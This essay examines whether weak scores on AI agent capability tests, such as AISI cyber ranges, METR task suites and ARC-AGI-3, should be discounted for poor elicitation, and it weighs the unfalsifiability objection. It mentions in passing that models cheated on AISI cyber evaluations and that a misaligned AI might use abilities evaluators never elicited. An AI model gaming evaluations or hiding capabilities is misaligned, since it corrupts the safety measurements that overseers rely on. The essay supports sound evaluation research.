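# The unfalsifiability objection to discounting weak scores on AI agent tests

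## What a low score on an agent task is

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. They check, for instance, whether a model can break into a company network without human help, or whether it can give someone with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making a biological weapon. A high score on such a test is fairly easy to read: the model did the thing, at least under test conditions, unless it cheated. (Cheating does happen. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found some in all of its cyber capability evaluations.)

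A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may be unable to do the task, or it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a working tool or more time. Evaluators therefore often treat a low score as weak evidence of safety, and critics reply that this makes safety impossible to demonstrate. The dispute is mostly about agent tasks.

### Agentic evaluations, scaffolds and elicitation

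The older, simpler way to test a model is to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools such as a command line or a browser to work through a task with many steps. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. For example, AISI uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into an attack chain. The model is given initial access to the network and has to reach the end of the chain by itself.

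*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from nine jurisdictions built tests of this kind. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the agent could either call one of several tools or return a final answer. Two other language models and a set of human annotators then judged the whole trajectory, meaning the task prompt, every tool call with its reasoning and output, and the final answer. These tests measured whether agents behave safely rather than what they can do. When a technical failure made a run impossible to assess, the annotators marked it "NA" instead of pass or fail. A test of ability needs the same care, because a crashed tool and an incapable model can both produce a score of zero.

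A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It runs the command the model has written, feeds the output back, and repeats this until the task ends or the budget runs out. Seah and colleagues used a simple scaffold that told the model to think step by step, plan before each tool call and reflect on earlier calls. Scaffolds can fail in simple ways. If the software cuts off long outputs, the model may never see the line it needed. If it stops every run after fifty commands, no model can finish a task that needs sixty.

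Building a good scaffold is one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. It estimates that the gains can match those from training the model with five to twenty times as much computation. AISI also found that raising the usual caps on computing budget during a test changes the measured ability of agents and how fast the field appears to be progressing.

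A model may also score low simply because it has learned to decline dangerous requests. For this reason, several of the biology scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a leading model of that September, come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, though even that version occasionally refused.

Elicitation headroom is the gap between the score a model obtained and the score it could reach with more elicitation. Nobody can measure it directly. If a later team gets a higher score from the same model, the headroom was at least as large as the increase, but its size remains unknown if the team can't raise the score.

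### Why small faults matter more on agent tasks

Elicitation matters on question tests too, but it affects their scores differently. If a better prompt raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 99%, its score rises by nine points, because a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. So a low score over hundreds of questions is decent evidence that the model does not know the subject.

Now give a model a task of 20 steps, all of which must go right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*²⁰:

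| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

The same improvement that added nine points on the question test adds about 70 on the agent task. A fix that makes each step slightly more reliable, such as clearer error messages or a tool that no longer mangles file names, can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, even if the model has learned nothing new.

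The example assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. Real agents do recover, and this helps them a great deal. If a model with 90% reliability per step detects each failure and retries once with the same odds, its reliability per step rises to 99%. A scaffold that only shows the model its error messages could then account for the whole jump from 12% to 82%.

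The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard, which can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 19 steps are easy and the last one takes a skill that the model lacks. The model will never finish, however much it improves on the other 19. Its final score alone won't distinguish it from a model that also fails but needs only a few repairs to succeed.

An evaluation is a null result when the model doesn't show the capability being tested. The miss rate is the probability that a test gives a low score to a model that has the capability. Bad luck alone can make it large. A model that finishes the 20-step task 12% of the time will fail ten runs in a row a little more than a quarter of the time. An evaluator who stops there records a zero for a model that succeeds about once in eight tries, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Poor elicitation raises the miss rate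 further.

Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1 include both kinds of test. On a multiple-choice test of virology with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test required it to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. The model met all five grading criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, although it did as well as possible on two of the criteria taken individually. Having to meet several requirements at once makes success less likely, just as having to complete several steps does. Anthropic puts little weight on this second result because the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Scores on agent tasks are also not always low. The same model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long agentic virology tasks, above the 0.80 that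 Anthropic treats as notable.

### From scores to restrictions

Low scores matter because companies have tied decisions to them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

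Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. A model crosses a further threshold, for AI research, if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably the cause.

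None of these thresholds is a test score, so the companies have to infer from the scores whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic sets marks for individual tests and also relies on the judgment of outside experts and its own staff. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 ability, though it said this was hard to say with full confidence. It applied the matching safeguards, including real-time filters and protection against theft of the model. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but still restricted access to some biology abilities.

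OpenAI acted on a still more tentative finding. In August 2026 it announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra, and that it had stepped up the testing of its safeguards and its security controls. It later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Outsiders cannot always tell what a different score would have changed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, discusses an exercise in which teams of people worked on biology problems with the newer model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know what score would have met it.

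### Discounting, and the objection to it

Discounting a null result means giving it less weight as evidence of safety because elicitation may have been insufficient. The discount can be small, as it was for one result on CoBench, an internal Anthropic test. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that part of the gap arose because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same budget, but judged that this had only a small effect on the absolute score. The company expects a model able to replace research staff to score at least 85%, and it still counted the result as evidence that Mythos 5.1 could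 not replace them.

The objection has force against a more sweeping discount, which would have set that result aside altogether. If evaluators may dismiss any low score because better elicitation might have raised it, no test result can show that a model is safe, and restrictions on the model then rest on the say-so of whoever imposes them.

Evaluators who want to keep discounting weak scores can try to limit how they do it. They can state in advance which results would reassure them. They can adopt an effort norm, a rule set in advance for how much elicitation an evaluation must include before its result counts. They can set a red-team budget of time, money or computing for people assigned to overturn a null result. Or they can calculate a trend-based bound, an upper estimate of a model's ability based on the progress of earlier models, with a margin for error. Any of these can be combined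 with a safety margin, an amount added to a measured score to allow for possible later improvements in elicitation.

### Where low scores still occur

As of late 2026, the leading models pass many of the older tests, so there are no weak scores on those tests to discount. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. Anthropic did not run its automated AI-research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

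Newer models can soon solve even the hardest tests. AISI spent five months on a range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 11 and all 12 of their completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Those runs had cyber safeguards off and a misconfiguration in the set-up. The null result for GPT-5.6 Sol still stands, because the newer systems are different models, not GPT-5.6 Sol with better elicitation. But AISI no longer has a range that the best models fail to solve.

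In cybersecurity, low scores now come mainly from attacks on real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skills, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. These labels reflect predicted difficulty, and the model's better score on Hard than on Medium suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions for the Critical level concern hardened systems, but OpenAI still rated the model Critical, so the lack of a successful attack in Irregular's tests cannot have decided the rating.

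In AI research, models still fall short on open-ended work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days, and Anthropic published METR's findings. The model was impressive in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It stayed below expert level on the tests that called for the most judgment, which were a set of conceptual arguments and Sunlight, a task that requires open-ended research and a written report. People already disagree about how much such results should count. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the next version, Mythos 5.2, is still below the AI-research threshold, and cites a METR estimate that AI already makes research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast.

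Weaker models fail more often, and many of them are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A third, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models in a joint British and American assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment included ExploitBench, which it describes as measuring whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known vulnerability. Low scores on open-weight models deserve particular caution because, once the files are public, anyone can continue the elicitation, including through further training, and the developer cannot take the model back.

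## Weak agent scores that better elicitation raised, and some it did not

Whether evaluators are right to discount low scores depends partly on how often a model that did badly scores higher when someone retests it with better elicitation. A clean comparison needs two scores from the same model on the same test, with only the elicitation changed. This excludes failures that only a newer model reversed, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy.

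Some rises look like elicitation at first and turn out not to be. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example of a model that reasons at length before it answers. The system card from OpenAI (2024) gives its results on a set of hacking challenges written for high-school competitions, with twelve attempts at each. A near-final version of the model solved 26.7% of them and the final version solved 43.0%. That is a large gain, but the model had changed, so it tells us nothing about headroom. (Neither version solved any of the college-level challenges.)

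### METR's test of o1 in 2024

METR's test of the same models is the best-known early case of an evaluator declining to trust a low score. OpenAI gave METR access to an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, six days after it got access to o1-preview itself.

METR ran the o1 models as agents on a suite of multi-step tasks in virtual environments. In a basic scaffold, they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than existing public models. Yet they seemed better than those models at making sensible plans, writing code in one go and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having the o1 models advise other models and having the agent choose from several options at each step. The adapted agents did about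 as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in METR's ordinary scaffold. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

METR reported that neither o1 model outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". According to OpenAI, METR's reasons were that the models' reasoning and planning looked strong, a small amount of work on the scaffold had produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought that only a small share of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, and it expected further gains from more compute at test time or a little extra training.

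The second reason is the most persuasive. If a few days of work can raise a model from below the public models to level with the best of them, there are probably more improvements to find. However, other models were acting on o1's advice in the adapted agent, so part of the improvement may be theirs. METR also had no time to test its forecast of further gains. And the improved agents only matched a model that was already public. OpenAI rated both o1 models low-risk for autonomy.

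### Three more early cases

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected other examples of poor elicitation by developers. One concerns RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of the benchmark when Anthropic tested it, although METR had previously got 0.51 from it on the same part. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap between testers may come from other differences in the set-up.

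Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Whether the higher score counts as hidden ability depends on how the agent is used. Someone writing software can run ten versions and keep the one that works. Extra attempts help an intruder much less if the first failure alerts the defenders.

The most dramatic example comes from Meta, which had used low scores on cyber tests to argue that a model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's argument therefore failed, but Stein-Perlman still accepts its conclusion that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Anyone counting how often discounting has been right has to decide how to count this case, because an evaluator who discounted the score would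 have been correct about the test but would have gained nothing by restricting the model.

### ARC-AGI-3, where the scaffold threw away the model's memory

Cleaner evidence came in 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves without instructions. The benchmark tests agents, though not for dangerous abilities, and the same models have two scores each on it.

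OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI found the first of these gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Its staff looked through the attempts and found two faults in how the official scaffold handled memory. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn with only a list of past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

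OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later made the same kind of comparison with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard scaffold and 99.9% for one that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Those are the best scores from each scaffold, at different reasoning effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the higher score also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000.

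At "low" effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the adapted one. Its standard score rose to 62.7% at "max" effort, and an evaluator who had only the standard results might reasonably have concluded that the model was nearing its limit there. In the adapted scaffold, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off.

The gap persisted in the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes the model as the first to reach 100%.

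ARC Prize stands by its standard score because it wants to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and it believes that a future AI with general human ability should be able to solve the games that way. This is a fair aim for a ranking. But the standard score would be the wrong one to use for a safety decision, because OpenAI offers both settings to its customers and uses them in its own products, so a malicious user would have them too.

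### How scores change with the token budget

Fixing those memory faults took some investigation, but other gains come just from letting the model run longer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the run ends at the cap even if the model is still making progress.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

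The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points. A run with the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average. If cost rises in proportion to the budget, the next five points would cost another $10 a run, and the five after that another $20. A criminal group could easily afford that, and so could AISI for a single task, but the cost becomes serious for an evaluator that has hundreds of tasks and repeats each several times.

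The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100% and some runs cannot recover. To find where extra spending becomes wasteful, AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On their difficult challenges, this cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose as extra tokens went to models that had already made a fatal error or reached a dead end.

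AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, widened the comparison to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. The study also explains that low caps do most harm on long tasks because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would need for the same work. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour's work at millions and a week's work at billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter for safety. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

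AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. AISI changed only the models' token budget. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14.

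According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025, because many older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and soon stopped making progress. A budget cap that barely affected scores in 2024 can therefore hide most of what a 2026 model can do. An evaluator who bases the discount on experience with older models will probably make it too small.

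AISI had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the contribution of its scaffold from that of the models. In some of its work, it also deliberately kept a low cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI explains that without the cap, the models succeed so often on its narrow hacking tasks that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. The cap keeps the models comparable, but AISI says it also lowers success rates, so those scores do not show the most the models can achieve.

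### Where more effort gained little

METR has repeatedly checked whether its scaffolds hold models back, and has mostly found that they don't. Its usual scaffolds are fairly simple. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals to choose which action to take. Sceptics suspected that AI companies' commercial coding agents, which have far more engineering behind them, would do much better.

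METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance could explain. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so any real difference probably favours Triframe, METR's scaffold, but neither comparison was statistically significant. Earlier trials with three other models had produced no major improvements.

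METR looked for faults that might have held the commercial agents back. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. It also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens to see whether Claude Code needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

This is good evidence against one popular reason for discounting METR's scores. It is weaker evidence about how much further scores could rise in general, because METR was comparing one competent set-up with another. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and GPT-5 would finish a run in Codex by offering further help even though there was no user. METR thought that some extra prompting, for example to discourage giving up early, might produce moderate gains. It also thought that a version of GPT-5 specialised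 for Codex might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling is less than the sixfold change that AISI saw from tokens in one model, but it could matter for a model close to a capability threshold.

The two institutes' results on tokens conflict less than they seem to. METR's increase began at 8 million tokens, whereas most of AISI's reported gain in software engineering came below 10 million. Scores may level off earlier on METR's tasks, but they don't level off that early on every software test. On TerminalBench, one of the two benchmarks, AISI found that scores were still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

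METR also judged, from a preliminary analysis, that only one of the Chinese models it tested from DeepSeek and Qwen would benefit substantially from more tokens. It had spent about one working day on elicitation per model, and it acknowledged that a much more effective scaffold might exist.

HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, is a clearer case of a plateau. Every model that AISI tested on it stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. If so, a small budget is a strong reason to discount a low score on a hacking task, but a much weaker one on a task where the model cannot find out that it is wrong. Some biology tasks may be of this kind, because only a laboratory could check the answer.

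### Why these cases do not give a miss rate

Twelve comparisons from these sources fit in one table:

| Model and test | Before | What changed | After | Same model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, METR's task suite | Below public models | Adapted scaffold | Level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, but with help from other models | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | METR's elicitation in place of Anthropic's | 0.51 | Yes | Stein-Perlman |
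| Google DeepMind model, AI research test | 0.15 | Several attempts | 0.72 | Apparently | Stein-Perlman |
| Model in Meta's cyber tests | 5% | Other researchers' elicitation | 100% | Apparently | Stein-Perlman |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | Memory settings | 38.3% | Yes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% | Memory settings | 98.6% | Yes | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Adapted scaffold | 100% | Yes | Mowshowitz |
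| A recent model, AISI hacking tasks | 40 minutes | 20 times the tokens | 4 hours | Yes | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR time horizon | ReAct | Claude Code | No clear difference | Yes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8 million tokens | 32 million tokens | Barely changed | Yes | METR |
| GPT-5, METR time horizon | Triframe | Codex | No significant difference | Yes | METR |
| Several models, HealthBench | Usual budget | More tokens | Plateau | Yes | AISI |

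Eight of the twelve cases show a clear rise, but that fraction is not a good estimate of how many low scores are wrong. Three of the eight come from one benchmark and have much the same cause, so they are closer to one discovery than three. A more serious problem is that a team usually has more to report when it triples a model's score than when it spends a month on a low score without raising it. METR is unusual in having written up a result of the second kind. Stein-Perlman describes his own examples as cherry-picked and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis.

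People also choose which low scores to re-examine. METR worked on o1's scaffold after seeing that the agent made good plans but kept failing. OpenAI looked into ARC-AGI-3 because it could not reconcile GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the model's performance elsewhere. Scores that surprise nobody get less scrutiny. They may be right more often, or they may contain errors that nobody has looked for.

A test's miss rate can be much lower than the share of its null results that are wrong, and selective publication can make that share look higher still. Suppose a laboratory tests 130 models for a capability. Ninety show it straight away, and the other 40 are null results. The laboratory then works harder to elicit the capability from all 40, and ten show it. Assume that the remaining 30 really lack it. The test missed ten of the 100 models that had the capability, so its miss rate is 10%. Ten of the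 40 null results were wrong, or 25%. If the laboratory publishes eight of the ten reversals and only three of the 30 confirmations, reversals make up eight of the eleven published cases, or 73%.

An evaluator looking at a particular low score needs the second of these figures, which depends on how many of the tested models have the capability. If hardly any of them did, nearly all null results would be correct, even with the same miss rate of 10%. Neither figure can be calculated from the table, because it doesn't count the models that succeeded first time or the null results that nobody revisited or wrote up.

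Secrecy may distort the record in the opposite direction. Someone who finds a way to make a model much better at breaking into networks has good reasons not to publish it, especially if they are a criminal. Some of the most important reversals could therefore be missing as well.

To get better data, evaluators would need to register every null result before anyone knew whether it would hold. Separate teams would then retest a random sample, with a fixed amount of extra effort and exactly the same version of the model, and publish every outcome. They would also need to record whether the higher score would have changed the safety decision, since in Meta's case it would not have. Some of the raw material may already exist, because researchers at AISI report both successful and unsuccessful elicitation experiments to their colleagues so that nobody repeats the work. Publishing these records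 in some form would supply many of the missing confirmations.

Even a full register could only give a lower limit for the miss rate, because some of the models that failed the retest might still have the capability. A more direct method is to test models already known to have it. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all of its completed runs, so an institute could give that model and range to several new teams, with ordinary scaffolds and budgets, without telling them the earlier result. The share of teams that reported a failure would be a true miss rate for one model on one task. It would probably understate the miss rate in other cases, since a capability that someone has already elicited is likely to be easier to find than one that nobody has.

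## The argument that discounted scores leave no way to show safety

The unfalsifiability objection does not depend on how often low scores turn out to be wrong. Even if elicitation headroom were usually small, an evaluator could dismiss any particular low score by supposing that this model was the exception. In steps, the objection goes:

1. A low score supports the claim that a model is safe only if the evaluators elicited its abilities well enough.
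2. Anyone can always deny that they did, because some better prompt, tool or budget might have raised the score.
3. So no low score supports the claim that a model is safe.
4. So anyone who follows the rule "restrict a model unless someone has shown it to be safe" will restrict every model.

High scores can't help the developer either, since they are evidence of danger. The restriction therefore follows whatever the model does in the test.

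This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its steps have appeared separately, but no published critic seems to have combined them into a complaint about capability tests. The writers who come closest want more restrictions.

### Who has argued what

People often call arguments about AI risk unfalsifiable, but they are usually not talking about test scores. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for a theory that makes no testable predictions about current AI systems. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its training taught it to sound that way, so its friendliness reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting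 to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI into premises, reports a similar charge from the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation.

These critics are writing about motives and extinction, but the cookie example fits low scores quite well, because one can also say "the elicitation might have been poor" about any result.

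The first two steps have support from Peter Barnett (a different Barnett) and Lisa Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can show what a model is at least able to do but cannot set an upper limit, since there are "no principled methods" for telling whether elicitation is optimal. They cite GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on Meta's cyber tests. A new scaffold from Google called Project Naptime raised its score to 71% with one attempt at each problem, and repeated attempts raised it to 100%.

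But they do not go as far as step 3. They write that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own", so it could still be weak evidence. They also accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of a model, if the evaluators were better than any attacker at finding its dangerous abilities.

Several people have proposed versions of the rule in step 4. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to prove their models safe, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Miotti and Wasil also want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart go further and propose that regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind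 its evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. If there is no principled way to tell whether it was, the halt looks hard to avoid. This is the closest published version of the whole argument, but Barnett and Thiergart would see a halt as the right response to ignorance, while a critic would see it as proof that the rule is absurd.

Anthropic used a rule of this kind, and it did not restrict every model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. When that version took effect in May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were still under its baseline safeguards, so the company believed it had made the case for each of them. Later that month it moved to stricter safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on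 the replacement policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The same rule led to different results at different times, which should not happen if the four steps are sound.

### Popper and the search that never ends

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. Claims that something exists, with no limit on where to look, fail this test. One of his examples in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) is the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can refute this, because that would require trying every formula with every pronunciation.

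The claim "some elicitation would reveal the capability" has the same form, with a prompt in place of the Latin formula. The critics are right that a thousand failed prompts would not refute it.

Popper did not think that an unfalsifiable claim such as "some elicitation would reveal the capability" had to be false or meaningless. One success proves it true, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. The same success would refute the opposite claim, "no elicitation would reveal the capability", so that claim is falsifiable. By Popper's standard, a developer who calls a model incapable is making a scientific claim, and the doubter is not. But Popper thought a claim earned credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and a developer who has barely tried to elicit a capability has not made a serious attempt.

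The unlimited claim is also too weak to be much use to people worried about safety. If "some elicitation" includes any amount of further training, the claim is probably true of many models that everyone considers harmless. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Further training can help a model to try, but at some point it begins to teach the model something new. A regulator mostly needs to know whether anyone is likely to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model as it stands, and how much effort that would take.

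The claim that more elicitation would reveal a capability becomes testable once someone limits the effort. If the limit is four specialists, one month and $100,000 of computing, an evaluator can make that effort and see whether the capability appears. Anthropic's old policy set a limit of roughly this kind. Its researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. They were also asked to allow for later improvements, but only for techniques open to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

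The claim still needs careful wording. "A prompt exists that four specialists could have found in a month" is nearly as hard to refute as the Latin formula, since they could have typed an astronomical number of prompts. Their failure counts against the prediction that a competent team with this budget will probably succeed. One failure does not strictly refute even that prediction, because the predicted success is only probable.

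A limit based on attackers also leaves out the risk from a misaligned AI acting by itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such an AI might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit. The failure of four specialists is better evidence about what criminals could do with the model than about what the model could do alone.

### When evaluators blame the set-up

Step 2 has a long history outside AI. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because the physicist also relies on theories about the instruments. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

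The claim that a model can do a task predicts a high score on an agent test only if other assumptions hold. The scaffold has to show the model what its commands did, the budget has to be large enough to finish the task, the grader has to recognise a correct answer, and the model has to try. A low score shows that the model lacks the ability or that one of these assumptions is false, and someone determined to blame an assumption can always do so.

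But evaluators can check most of the assumptions separately. METR did so when it found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces. If a model already known to have the capability succeeds in the same set-up, that rules out several reasons for discounting a weak score.

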